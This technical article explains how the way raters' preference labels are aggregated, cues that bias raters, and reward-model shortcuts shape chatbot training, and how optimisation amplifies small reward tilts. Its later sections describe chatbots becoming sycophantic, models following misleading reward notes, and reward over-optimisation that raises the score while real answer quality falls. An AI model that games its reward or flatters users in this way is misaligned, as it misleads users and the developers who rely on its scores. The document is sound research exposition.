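### Three ways to use raters' labels

If a developer combines five raters' judgements by majority vote, three votes for the warm business-plan answer, A, produce the same label as five. An average would preserve the fact that only 60% of raters chose A in the first case, but the developer loses that information if they later reduce the average to a winner and a loser.

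Pooled training keeps the five judgements separate, so the reward model learns from three votes for A and two for B, with no information about who cast them.

Using a single rater is the cheapest way to label a pair. A budget of 10,000 labels then covers 10,000 pairs, rather than the 2,000 it would cover with five raters each, so the reward model has more variety to learn from. But nobody can tell whether a second rater would have agreed. According to Zhang and colleagues, public preference datasets before theirs contained either one rater's judgement per pair or a merged label, so outsiders couldn't use them to study disagreement.

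On average, a single rater picked at random chooses A as often as a pool of raters does. With enough data, using one rater or a pool for each comparison should therefore lead to similar scores. This depends on how the developer assigns the work, because the effects of idiosyncratic cues cancel out only among raters who judge similar material. If one rater who is unusually easy to charm judges all the questions about business plans, the reward model can't distinguish her reaction from one that everybody shares.

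### Which cues cancel

Suppose that A and B are equally good and that raters normally split evenly between them. A cue then affects 20% of the labels and raises the chance of A in those from 50% to 65%. If f is the affected fraction and δ is the size of the shift, the overall share for A becomes

0.50 + f × δ = 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.53

In the Bradley-Terry model, a share of 53% corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.53 / 0.47), or about 0.12, in favour of A. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the same f and δ to illustrate how strained raters could shift a dataset. The real values could be much smaller or larger.

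Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of the share the cue has already shifted, but doesn't remove the shift. With 100 labels, the observed share would typically fall within about 5 percentage points of 53%, and with 10,000, within about half a point.

Majority voting widens the reward gap between two responses when raters slightly prefer one of them. If five independent raters each choose response A with probability 0.53, the probability that at least three choose it is 0.556. A reward model fitted to these majority labels has a gap of 0.23, nearly twice the gap it would have if fitted to the individual labels. With more raters per pair, the probability that the majority chooses A approaches 1.

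| How the developer uses the labels | Share of labels for A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Individual labels, no cue | 0.50 | 0 |
| Individual labels, shared cue | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Majority of 5, shared cue | 0.556 | 0.23 |
| Majority of 25, shared cue | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Majority of 101, shared cue | 0.73 | 0.98 |

These figures assume the cue affects each rater separately. If it instead affected all five raters on one pair in five and nobody on the others, the majority would pick A 55.3% of the time, which is almost the same.

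Now suppose the cue affects every rater, but in different directions. Half the raters choose A 65% of the time, and the other half choose it 35% of the time. A then receives 50% of the individual labels, and also 50% of the majority labels if the developer draws the five raters at random. The fitted gap is zero in both cases.

An idiosyncratic cue can still hide part of a real difference between two answers, though it doesn't create a false one. Suppose A deserves a lead of 1 point, and the cue adds a point to that lead for half the raters and subtracts a point for the rest. The first half choose A 88% of the time and the second half 50%. Together they choose it 69% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.80 points.

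Majority voting also enlarges real differences in quality. With five raters, a real lead of 1 point becomes about 1.95, so the cue doesn't grow relative to the quality of the answers. Voting mainly increases the overall scale of the scores, which acts like a weaker KL penalty unless the developer raises λ to compensate.

### Majority labels and overconfidence

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) proves a general version of this result for yes-or-no labels. A Bradley-Terry reward model with linear scores has the same mathematical form.

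In their basic model, every item has measurable features. For a pair of chatbot answers, these might be the differences in warmth and in the number of concrete figures. All labelers share the same feature weights, and the logistic function turns the weighted sum into the chance of a "yes". A training program has to recover the relative weights, which determine which answer scores higher, and the overall scale, which determines how confident the predictions are.

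Training on individual labels recovers both the relative weights and the scale. Training on majority labels recovers the relative weights but inflates the scale by a factor that grows in proportion to √m, where m is the number of labelers per item. The table above shows the same pattern, with the gap roughly doubling from 0.48 to 0.98 when the number of raters increases about fourfold, from 25 to 101. The inflated scores correctly describe how often a majority would choose A, but greatly overstate how often one person would.

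Majority labels also discard information. A majority of 100 raters will almost certainly choose A whether 73% of people prefer it or 90% do, so the majority label can't distinguish these cases. It reveals the strength of a preference only when opinion is close to evenly split. In the standard case that Cheng and colleagues analyse, the fraction of items this applies to is proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of labels per item. With 100 labels per item, the variance of the estimated relative weights falls by a factor of about 100 if training uses every label, but only by about 10 if it uses majority votes.

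The developer can't always correct the scale afterwards. A dataset in which 55.6% of the labels favour A could come from majority votes among five people who each choose A 53% of the time, or from single raters who choose it 55.6% of the time. A developer who knows that five people voted and that their choices follow the logistic curve can work back to 53%. Cheng and colleagues show that without this information, the merged labels are consistent with any scale.

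Training on vote shares avoids the problem. A hard label names one winner, while a soft label gives the proportion of votes for each option. If 73 of 100 raters choose A and the reward model predicts A with probability q, the average penalty over the individual votes is

−0.73 × ln(q) − 0.27 × ln(1 − q)

This is also the penalty for the soft label "73% A". Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) point out in *Same Target, Different Basins* that drawing a new hard label for each item at random from the recorded votes has the same objective as soft labels when averaged over many draws.

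They tested the methods on 10,000 small photographs that many people had sorted into ten categories. Calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its actual success rate, was about 0.019 for both soft labels and randomly drawn votes, compared with 0.070 for majority labels. Accuracy differed much less, at 85.7% with majority labels and about 87% with the other two. When only 5 to 50 votes per image were available, methods that used one vote at a time did better than soft labels in all 12 comparisons. With only five runs per comparison, none of these differences was convincing on its own.

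People usually share an idea of the right answer when classifying photographs, but less so when judging a chatbot's tone. Whatever the material, training on individual votes has the same target as training on vote shares. If a shared cue has moved the share from 50% to 53%, the target is 53% in both kinds of training.

### The case for majority voting

Majority votes have an advantage when the developer's assumptions about raters are wrong. Some raters may click almost at random, and others may be far more decisive than the logistic curve predicts. Cheng and colleagues show that when the curve is wrong, adding more individual labels per item eventually stops improving the estimated weights. With majority labels, the estimates keep improving, though slowly. The exact shape of the curve matters less for a majority vote because the vote depends mainly on which option most people favour.

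Merging votes also loses less information when raters split almost evenly on most pairs, because it mostly removes noise. When nearly every pair has an obvious winner, the majority labels contain hardly any dissent, and the fitted scores can become unstable.

Another option is to estimate each labeler's reliability and then train on all the labels. Cheng and colleagues show that this can combine the faster improvement from training on individual labels with protection against assuming the wrong curve. It requires records of who gave each label and good estimates of reliability.

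None of these methods protects against a shared cue. The robustness result allows raters to differ in how reliably they apply the weights, but it assumes they all use the same weights. If every rater gives warmth extra weight because of how the screen presents the question, the method recovers that extra weight too. In the even-split example, hiring more raters per pair makes the majority choose A more often, even though neither answer is better.

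### Disagreement in real chatbot ratings

Zhang and colleagues found that raters disagreed about which chatbot answer was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They called these pairs "diverging," a label they did not apply when every rater declared a tie or had only a slight preference.

Zhang and colleagues, who presented their work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, attribute most of the disagreement to unclear prompts and differences in style, which suggests that carelessness isn't the main cause. In the samples of diverging pairs they examined, the amount of detail played a part in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. A majority vote on such pairs discards real opinions along with any idiosyncratic cues.

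A single feature, such as length, can also have both shared and idiosyncratic effects. Earlier research found that raters as a group tend to favour longer answers, while Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. Pooling labels would cancel these individual differences and leave the group's overall preference for longer answers.

To see what reward models learn from such data, the researchers trained two on each dataset, one with the majority labels and the other with the individual labels. They tested these models on about 500 new pairs per dataset and calculated, for each pair, the predicted probability that a rater would choose the higher-scoring answer. This probability is at least 0.5, and a higher value means a more decisive prediction.

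| Pairs in the test | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, individual | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most raters declared a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverging, with strong preferences for both answers | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

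Training on individual labels made the predictions less decisive, as Cheng and colleagues' work would suggest. On the MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, the average probability fell from 0.79 to 0.67.

The lower confidence was also more realistic. Across all test pairs from MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels gave its preferred answer an average probability of 76%, but it predicted individual raters' choices correctly only 66% of the time. For the model trained on individual labels, both figures were about 65%. In HelpSteer2, the majority model was overconfident by about 4 percentage points and the individual model by 1. This is a rough comparison of averages, but it fits the prediction that majority labels cause overconfidence. Accuracy was slightly lower with individual labels in both datasets.

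Training on individual labels did not solve the problem of disagreement, however. In MultiPref, the model trained this way was about as decisive on pairs where raters diverged (0.663) as on pairs where they agreed (0.669), and it was even more decisive where some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a smaller score difference could identify pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. Given one such pair and one on which raters agreed, the models had the smaller difference on the disputed pair only 44% to 49% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

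In principle, a Bradley-Terry model can represent a divided group by giving two answers similar scores. But the test pairs were new, so the model had to predict disagreement from the text alone. A long, carefully formatted answer may get a high score because many raters like that style, even if others dislike it. Reward models that predicted a range of scores for each answer were better at finding disputed pairs.

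Replacing the raters with an AI judge doesn't avoid this difficulty. A language model that Zhang and colleagues used as a judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where people disagreed and in 73.1% of those where they agreed. When one model labels an entire dataset, there are also no other judges to offset its tendencies.

### How pooled training counts votes

Pooled training keeps every vote but gives a reluctant vote the same weight as a firm one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyse the consequences in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week or the question on her screen. Most unintended rater cues are hidden context in this sense.

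When labels depend on hidden context, Bradley-Terry training provably ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer from the same set. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

In Xing's example of uneven attention, most raters preferred A to B, but the fitted model scored B higher because B had the higher Borda count. A's average win rate was 60%, while B's was 64% (40% against A and 88% against C).

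With only two answers, the Borda count favours the one with more votes. Suppose six raters find the warm answer, A, better by 0.1 points, and four find the critical answer, B, better by 3 points. On average, B is better by 1.14 points. But if all ten vote for the answer they prefer, A gets 60% of the votes and the fitted gap is 0.41 in its favour, because each vote counts equally however strong the rater's preference.

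The result depends on the six raters voting consistently even though their preference is tiny. If their choices instead follow the Bradley-Terry model, each of them picks A only 52.5% of the time. The four with strong views pick A about 5% of the time, so A's overall share is 33% and B leads by 0.69 in log-odds. The reward model can then learn something about the strength of preferences from how random the choices are.

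A shared cue can remove that useful randomness. Suppose A opens with a compliment that always wins over the six undecided raters, while the other four vote as before. A's share rises from 33% to 62%, and B's lead of 0.69 becomes a lead of 0.49 for A. The compliment can do this without changing anyone's firm opinion, because the votes of raters who hardly cared count as much as the others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical example with more serious consequences. A company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, and most of its customers come from high-income families. These customers slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Poorer students need to know about the grant to work out whether they can afford college, but training on the majority's preferences makes the chatbot mention it less.

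The scores rank answers in the same order as their average value to raters under certain conditions, for example when the hidden influences vary independently from answer to answer, follow the same distribution for every answer, and meet a further technical condition that common kinds of noise satisfy. Such noise may distort the scores without changing their order. But a cue that consistently favours warm answers raises their average value at the moment of rating, so recovering that average would preserve the cue's effect.

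Averaging numerical scores would give strong preferences more influence. If the ten raters' scores reflected their true preferences, B would win by 1.14 points. But people use rating scales differently, and a few raters who give extreme scores could dominate the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

The Borda count can even work against an answer that some people love. In a simulation, the researchers numbered options from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number to everyone. Each higher option was worth twice its number in half of all judgements and nothing in the rest, so its average value equalled its number. An option's chance of beating a random alternative works out at about 90% just below 0.8 and 45% just above it. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, so the model ranked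 options of moderate value above divisive ones with a higher average value. A flattering answer that half the raters disliked could lose in the same way.

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran an experiment with real ratings in which the hidden context was the question raters were asked. In half of a public dataset from Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on the whole set, then compared safe and harmful responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

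The model trained on the helpfulness ratings scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on the harmlessness ratings and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The combined training data didn't show which question each rater had answered, so the model had to combine two different standards into one score. The developers chose both questions deliberately, but the data also wouldn't show an accidental change of wording between two groups of raters.

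### When raters work under the same conditions

Raters at the same company may have the same instructions, supervisors and recent assignments. Their choices can then resemble one another more than those of people picked at random, so each additional rater provides less new information. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the Kish design effect:

D = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Here n is the number of raters in each cluster, such as a company's team, and ρ is the correlation between the choices of two raters in the same cluster. Dividing the total number of raters by D gives the number of independent raters who would provide the same precision.

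Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with one label each and a correlation of 0.1 between labels in the same cluster. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 labels give about as much information as 48 independent ones. If the correlation is 0.2, the equivalent number falls to about 25.

Correlation between raters doesn't change the average shift caused by a cue. In the example with f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the expected share for A is 0.53 with or without it. But correlation makes the shift harder to notice. With 1,000 independent raters, a 3-point shift is almost twice the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation. If correlation reduces those raters to the equivalent of 48 independent ones, the same shift is less than half the standard error, and a developer could easily dismiss it as chance.

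Adding raters to the same five clusters would hardly help. If each cluster grew from 200 people to 2,000, the 10,000 raters would be equivalent to about 50 independent ones. Spreading the original 1,000 raters over 50 clusters of 20 would make them equivalent to about 345. The extra clusters would help cancel a cue whose direction differs from company to company, but not one that comes from a rating screen all the companies use.

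Nobody has directly measured the correlation among people who rate chatbot answers, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge. Even a correlation of 0.1 implies large differences between clusters. If raters chose A half the time overall, the share choosing A in a typical cluster would be about 16 percentage points above or below 50%.

The even-split example implies a much lower correlation. Suppose the affected 20% of labels all came from one cluster in five, where raters chose A 65% of the time, while those in the other clusters chose it 50% of the time. The correlation would be about 0.014, and 1,000 raters would provide as much information as roughly 260 independent ones. The figure of 48 therefore illustrates how severe the loss could be, but the loss in practice may be much smaller.

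### Why agreement checks miss a shared cue

Developers often use agreement between raters as a sign of quality. Low agreement can expose raters who click at random, since their choices match others' only by chance. But a cue that everyone responds to in the same way also makes raters agree more.

Suppose again that A and B are equally good. Two raters who each choose at random will agree 50% of the time. If a warm tone leads each of them to choose the warm answer 80% of the time, they will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would rise from 0 to 0.36 if the warm answer appeared equally often on the left and the right. A developer might take this as evidence that the raters had become more careful.

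A weaker cue would barely raise agreement between raters. With an overall share of 53%, two independent raters agree 50.2% of the time. A developer would need about 300,000 pairs with two ratings each to reliably distinguish this from 50%, and the tiny increase would look like an improvement.

Removing raters who disagree with the majority can strengthen the effect of an unintended cue. For example, ten raters might judge pairs of equally good answers. Eight always choose the warmer answer because of how the question is worded, and two ignore the wording and choose it half the time. Warm answers get 90% of the votes. The two raters who ignore the wording look unreliable because they match the majority only half the time. If the developer drops them, warm answers get 100% of the votes.

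Filtering pairs instead of people carries the same risk. Zhang and colleagues report that the original release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement. This probably removed some careless ratings, along with pairs on which people had different tastes. It would not have removed pairs on which raters agreed because of a shared cue, so those would make up a larger share of the remaining data.

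## From a small tilt in the ratings to a habit in the outputs

A cue that moves raters from an even split to 53% in favour of the warm answer adds only about 0.12 to that answer's lead. But a reward model can amplify this tilt when scoring new answers, and optimisation can turn a small lead into a large difference in what the chatbot writes. Experiments support both claims, though mostly for features such as lists and bold text, which are much easier to plant and count than the effects of a rater's politeness.

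### Why a reward model can overrate a surface feature

A reward model learns whatever helps it predict raters' choices. In a dataset where raters cared only about accuracy, the more accurate answer might also be the longer one in 70% of pairs. A small reward model may be unable to check the facts, but it can easily detect length. If it relies on length alone, the best fit scores the longer answer ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85 points, higher, even though length had no influence on the raters. Padding an answer with empty sentences could then raise its score without improving it.

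Real data contain similar patterns. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, examined about 50,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena. Preferred answers averaged 192 words, and rejected ones averaged 160. Lists appeared in 39% of the preferred answers and 32% of the rejected ones. We can't tell from the votes alone whether longer answers won because they contained more information or because their length impressed people.

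Counterfactual pairs are two versions of an answer that differ mainly in one feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made such pairs for length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, which they define as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. A language model rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions carried traces of rewriting. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three judgements per pair and a majority vote. Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preferences, scored the same pairs.

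Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison was −0.12 for the human judgements and +0.36 for a strong reward model. People slightly disliked the added features, while the reward model tended to score responses higher for them. The gap was widest for jargon and vagueness, where the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs. For lists, the choices differed on only about 15% of pairs, because people liked lists too.

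Some of the difference could come from counting wins instead of comparing scores. In a sample of the reward models' training data, the answer with a list was chosen in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had a list. A reward model that learned exactly this preference would score a list version 0.64 points higher than an otherwise identical answer, so it would rank the list version first every time. Its scores would be right, but a count of wins would make the preference look unanimous. This can't explain the results for jargon and vagueness, since a reward model that picked at random would have disagreed with people only half the time.

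In the training data, the chosen answer was the one with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one answer had it, but people's preference for jargon was weaker when it was the main difference between two answers. Perhaps technical words often accompany real expertise, and the reward model learned to favor the words themselves. This comparison is rough because the training data merge several datasets, including one that researchers designed to correct biases in automatic judges, so the labels are not a plain record of what raters chose.

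Sycophancy followed a different pattern. The reward models preferred the sycophantic version about as often as people did, or somewhat less. Chatbots acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for people. A developer who replaced human raters with such a judge could therefore make this bias worse.

### What reward models memorise

A surface rule such as "longer is better" has many exceptions in the training data, which ought to weaken it. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) reports evidence that reward models memorise the exceptions and keep the rule.

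The researchers trained a small reward model 25 times on different selections of users, leaving out each user's judgements five times. They defined a pair's memorisation score as the average probability that the model gave to the user's choice when the pair was in the training data, minus the average when it was not. Averages of 90% and 60%, for example, would give a score of 30 percentage points. They then looked for features of the answers that predicted a pair's score.

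The reward models judged unseen pairs well when the user had chosen the longer or more complex answer. When the user had preferred the simpler one, the models usually needed to have seen that pair in training. In some of the most heavily memorised pairs, the chosen answer was a single word. The models also generalised readily to pairs where users preferred an answer that complied with a request, but had to memorise those where users preferred a refusal. Memorised exceptions are of little use during optimisation, because the policy writes new answers and the reward model scores them by its general preference for length, complexity and compliance.

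The reward models also learned patterns that came from how researchers had assembled the data. One dataset, PRISM, contains answers from 21 chatbots, and the chatbot's identity predicted the reward models' performance better than anything else about the answers. The models had picked up each chatbot's style and favoured the chatbots that users generally liked. They did worst on unseen pairs in which a usually unpopular chatbot had won.

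In the other dataset, which Verhoeven and colleagues call Community, every answer to a given prompt came from the same chatbot. Here the reward models did much worse on unseen judgements from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second recruitment wave, so the effects of education and recruitment are hard to separate. Verhoeven and colleagues favour recruitment as the explanation because they found no difference in the group's English or its topics. Either way, even if a reward model isn't told who gave a label, it may be able to identify a group of raters from their prompts and learn the group's habits, including any cues its members share.

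Memorisation was also strongest for pairs where the user had a clear preference, which is where it is least needed. In PRISM, the training method used the strength of users' preferences, which may partly explain this. But the pattern also appeared in Community, where the method did not use preference strength.

The sycophancy measures had little influence overall. The reward models were markedly less accurate at predicting users' choices on unseen pairs when only the chosen answer accepted the user's framing without question, which suggests that they did not exaggerate users' preference for agreement.

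These associations don't prove that a feature caused the memorisation. The main reward models had only a billion parameters, although a smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions. Leaving each pair out only five times also makes the individual scores noisy.

### How much biased data it takes

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues planted a preference in otherwise neutral data to see how quickly a reward model would learn it. They started with 71,600 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had scored, and removed every pair that contained the format they wanted to test. They then added pairs whose two answers were identical except that one used a list, and always marked the list version as preferred.

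| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | List version wins | Bold version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

For lists, most of the change came from the first 0.14%, which is at most about 100 pairs. So few pairs could have a large effect because the planted pairs were the only evidence about lists in the training data. A normal dataset would contain other evidence. If 7,000 of 70,000 pairs differed in whether they used a list, and raters split evenly on them, adding 490 pairs that always favoured lists would raise the share favouring lists to 53.3% and produce a fitted gap of about 0.13.

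A cue's influence therefore depends on how often it affects pairs that differ in the relevant feature, not on its share of the whole dataset. A few hundred polite reactions could largely determine what a reward model learns about something rare, such as a particular way of ending a conversation, even though they would hardly change its general preference for longer answers.

The experiment used no human raters, and its planted pairs were unusually clear evidence. A real cue would appear in pairs that also differ in content, and raters would not respond to it every time.

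### When every label is correct

A model can learn a shortcut even when every label in its training data is correct. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) trained language models to choose the correct option in multiple-choice questions where that option always carried the note "Reward: 5" and the wrong ones "Reward: 0".

Jia and Wu then moved the high reward to a wrong option. On a test of common-sense questions, the models chose that option 97–100% of the time, compared with 12–16% for models trained without notes. Replacing "Reward" with the made-up word "Florp" during training had the same effect. When the notes were absent, the models still got 72–78% of the questions right, so a developer who tested them only that way would have missed the problem.

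How often a model followed a misleading note depended heavily on how often the notes had been right in training. On a set of science questions, a model trained with notes that were right half the time followed misleading ones in 5% of cases, while a model trained with notes that were always right did so in 95%. Telling two of the models to ignore the notes hardly helped.

Most of these experiments used ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, but Jia and Wu also tried direct preference optimisation. With λ at 0.05, the misleading note led the model to score the wrong option highest on 81% of questions. At 0.1, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, the figure was 62%. These percentages reflect only which letter the model was most likely to write next, because its generated answers hit the test's length limit before reaching a conclusion.

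The finding applies to cues that end up in text the model can read. For example, if a developer left raters' confidence scores beside the answers in a training file, a model could learn to depend on the scores. But Jia and Wu did not test reinforcement learning with a learned reward model, and their notes were synthetic.

### How optimisation multiplies a small gap

For a fixed reward model, an exact formula gives the policy that best balances the average score against the KL penalty. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score / λ), and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If a cue adds Δr to the warm answer's lead over the critical one, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that it multiplies the odds of the warm answer by

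exp(Δr / λ)

If a model starts out writing the warm answer 30% of the time, the odds of that answer are 0.43. With λ at 0.1, a gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds by 3.3 and raises the warm answer's share to about 59%. If the developer had used majority labels from five raters, the same cue would have produced a gap of 0.225 and a share of about 80%.

| λ | Warm answers, gap of 0.12 | Warm answers, gap of 0.23 |
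|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 83% | 97% |

This idealised calculation assumes that the model has only two possible answers, that they are equally good apart from the cue, and that training reaches the exact optimum. The 53% and the values of λ are illustrations, not measurements.

Under the formula, a model that started with an even split and trained with λ at 1 would write the warm answer 53% of the time, as often as raters chose it. With a smaller λ, the model would exaggerate the raters' preference and write the warm answer more often than that.

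The quality of the answers still matters. If the critical answer deserved a lead of 1 point, a cue worth 0.12 would leave it 0.88 ahead. With λ at 0.1, the cue would still multiply the odds of the warm answer by 3.3, but the model would write that answer less than once in 10,000 replies. A small cue matters most when the answers are otherwise nearly equal, which is also when raters are most likely to be influenced by something trivial.

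Best-of-N sampling returns the highest-scoring answer, so even a tiny lead can decide the result. If every warm answer scored slightly above every critical one, the system would return a warm answer whenever it drew at least one. If 30% of the model's answers are warm, that happens 76% of the time with four draws and 97% with ten. In practice, scores also vary for other reasons, so a lead of 0.12 would often make no difference.

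*From Lists to Emojis* tested whether training amplifies the planted format biases. The researchers started with a chatbot that already used many lists and a lot of bold text. A reward model ranked five of the chatbot's answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained the chatbot on the best and worst using direct preference optimisation. The chatbot then used both formats more, regardless of which of four reward models ranked the answers. One of these reward models had been trained without any planted pairs and was almost neutral about lists when the answers were otherwise the same. Answers with lists may therefore have scored well for other reasons, such as better organisation.

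The increase was greater when the chatbot kept producing new answers for the reward model to rank. The researchers compared a single round of training on 60,000 prompts with three rounds of 20,000, starting from a model with weaker habits. The first round of 20,000 made the chatbot about as biased as the single round of 60,000 did, and the later rounds increased the bias. PPO, a reinforcement learning method that also scores new answers throughout training, produced a stronger bias than the single 60,000-prompt round too. A chatbot can easily raise its score by changing the format of its answers, and it can do so again in each new round.

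### When a behaviour becomes more common

Shapira and colleagues generalise the two-answer calculation to a model with any number of possible answers. For a prompt that contains a false claim, they give each answer the value 1 if it agrees with the claim and 0 if it corrects it. The change in the share of agreeing answers is then

Cov(agreement, exp(score / λ)) / average of exp(score / λ)

Both parts are calculated over the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive if the agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(score / λ) than the correcting ones. Optimisation makes agreement more common if the covariance is positive and less common if it is negative.

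The two-answer example fits this formula, which gives an increase of about 29 percentage points from the starting share of 30%. The increase depends heavily on the starting share. If the model agreed with a false claim only once in 1,000 replies, the same gap of 0.12 would raise the rate to about 3 in 1,000. Shapira and colleagues point out that there is therefore little sycophancy to amplify in a model that is confident in the correct answer.

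When optimisation is very weak, exp(score / λ) is nearly linear, so only the average scores matter. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. To connect this condition to the raters, Shapira and colleagues define a *mixed-pair bias statistic*, which is the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, taken over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data are unlimited, this statistic equals the difference in average scores.

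The statistic can be negative even when raters favour agreement in most pairs. Suppose there are ten agreeing answers and one correction. Raters choose each of nine agreeing answers over the correction 60% of the time, but they choose the tenth, which endorses something dangerous, only 1% of the time. The log-odds are +0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, so the average is about −0.09. The agreeing answers therefore score lower on average than the correction, although they win 54% of the comparisons overall.

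However, this exception quickly disappears as optimisation becomes stronger, because the policy stops writing the dangerous answer and that answer's low score no longer reduces agreement. In this example, agreement falls only while λ is above about 10. With λ at 0.1 and a starting share of 30%, agreement would rise to about 96%. The average score is therefore useful for predicting the direction in which training begins, but can be misleading about where it ends.

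Shapira and colleagues also allow for a reward model that can't reproduce the raters' choices exactly. They prove that the difference in average scores is at least

mixed-pair bias − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the average error in the predicted chances for mixed pairs, and all the chances lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they lie between 10% and 90%, an average error of 1 percentage point subtracts 0.11, so the result barely guarantees that a tilt of 0.12 survives. If the error is 2 points, the result no longer guarantees this. The tilt may well survive anyway, since this is a worst-case limit, but the proof gives little assurance about small cues.

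### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Strong optimisation can also reverse an improvement. For example, a model might respond to a false claim by correcting it 70% of the time, agreeing mildly 29% of the time and gushing with praise 1% of the time. The reward model scores these replies at 1, 0.5 and 1.5, but their real worth is 1, 0.5 and 0, so it overrates gushing.

| λ | Agreement, mild or gushing | Average score | Average real worth |
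|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 30% | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 22% | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 14% | 1.02 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 68% | 1.34 | 0.32 |

At first, optimisation replaces mild agreement with corrections, and the answers improve. Eventually gushing replies, which were initially rare, become the most common because they score highest. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would see no sign of a problem. This is called reward over-optimisation.

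Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied over-optimisation in synthetic experiments, in which a larger "gold" reward model stood in for people's true preferences. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's summary, the score that the policy was optimising kept rising after the gold score had started to fall. Later work found related problems in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Rater cues can create the errors that over-optimisation exploits, but so can limited data and a reward model's own shortcuts.

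### Does the tilt predict the direction?

To test their theory, Shapira and colleagues used questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken opinion. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer while admitting uncertainty, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models.

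The reward models gave answers that agreed with the user a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and scored corrections higher on the rest. The share of prompts where agreement scored higher was similar across reward models and rose slightly when the user challenged the model.

The researchers then applied best-of-N sampling to each group separately, and the results show that optimisation can reduce a bias as well as increase it. Drawing more answers made the selected answer more likely to be sycophantic where the reward model favoured agreement, and less likely where it favoured correction.

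This result follows partly from the method, because the same kind of score both sorted the prompts and picked the winning answers. It still shows that the tilt carries over to new answers, since the researchers had measured the tilt on answers from a different model. The average score also predicted the direction well enough here, although exceptions are possible in theory.

The share of prompts with a tilt towards agreement doesn't determine whether a chatbot becomes more sycophantic overall. If sycophancy rose by 20 percentage points on 35% of prompts and fell by 10 points on the rest, the changes would nearly cancel. Shapira and colleagues found that a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts than the version without this training. That fits the theory, but comparing two finished models can't show that raters' preferences caused the difference.

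The theory assumes a reward model fitted to unlimited data and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. Real training falls short of both, and the errors could weaken a tilt, strengthen it or create a new one. Shapira and colleagues argue that optimisation can't create a bias that the reward lacks. But the reward doesn't exactly match the raters' preferences, as the results for jargon and vagueness show, so a chatbot could develop a habit that its raters never favoured.

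### Which links researchers have measured with real raters

The evidence for each link comes from different experiments, and few of them involve a cue from a real rater.

| Link | Evidence from real ratings | Evidence from planted or constructed cases |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model learns a surface feature from the labels | Length, compliance and chatbot identity (Verhoeven and colleagues) | Lists and bold text (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues) |
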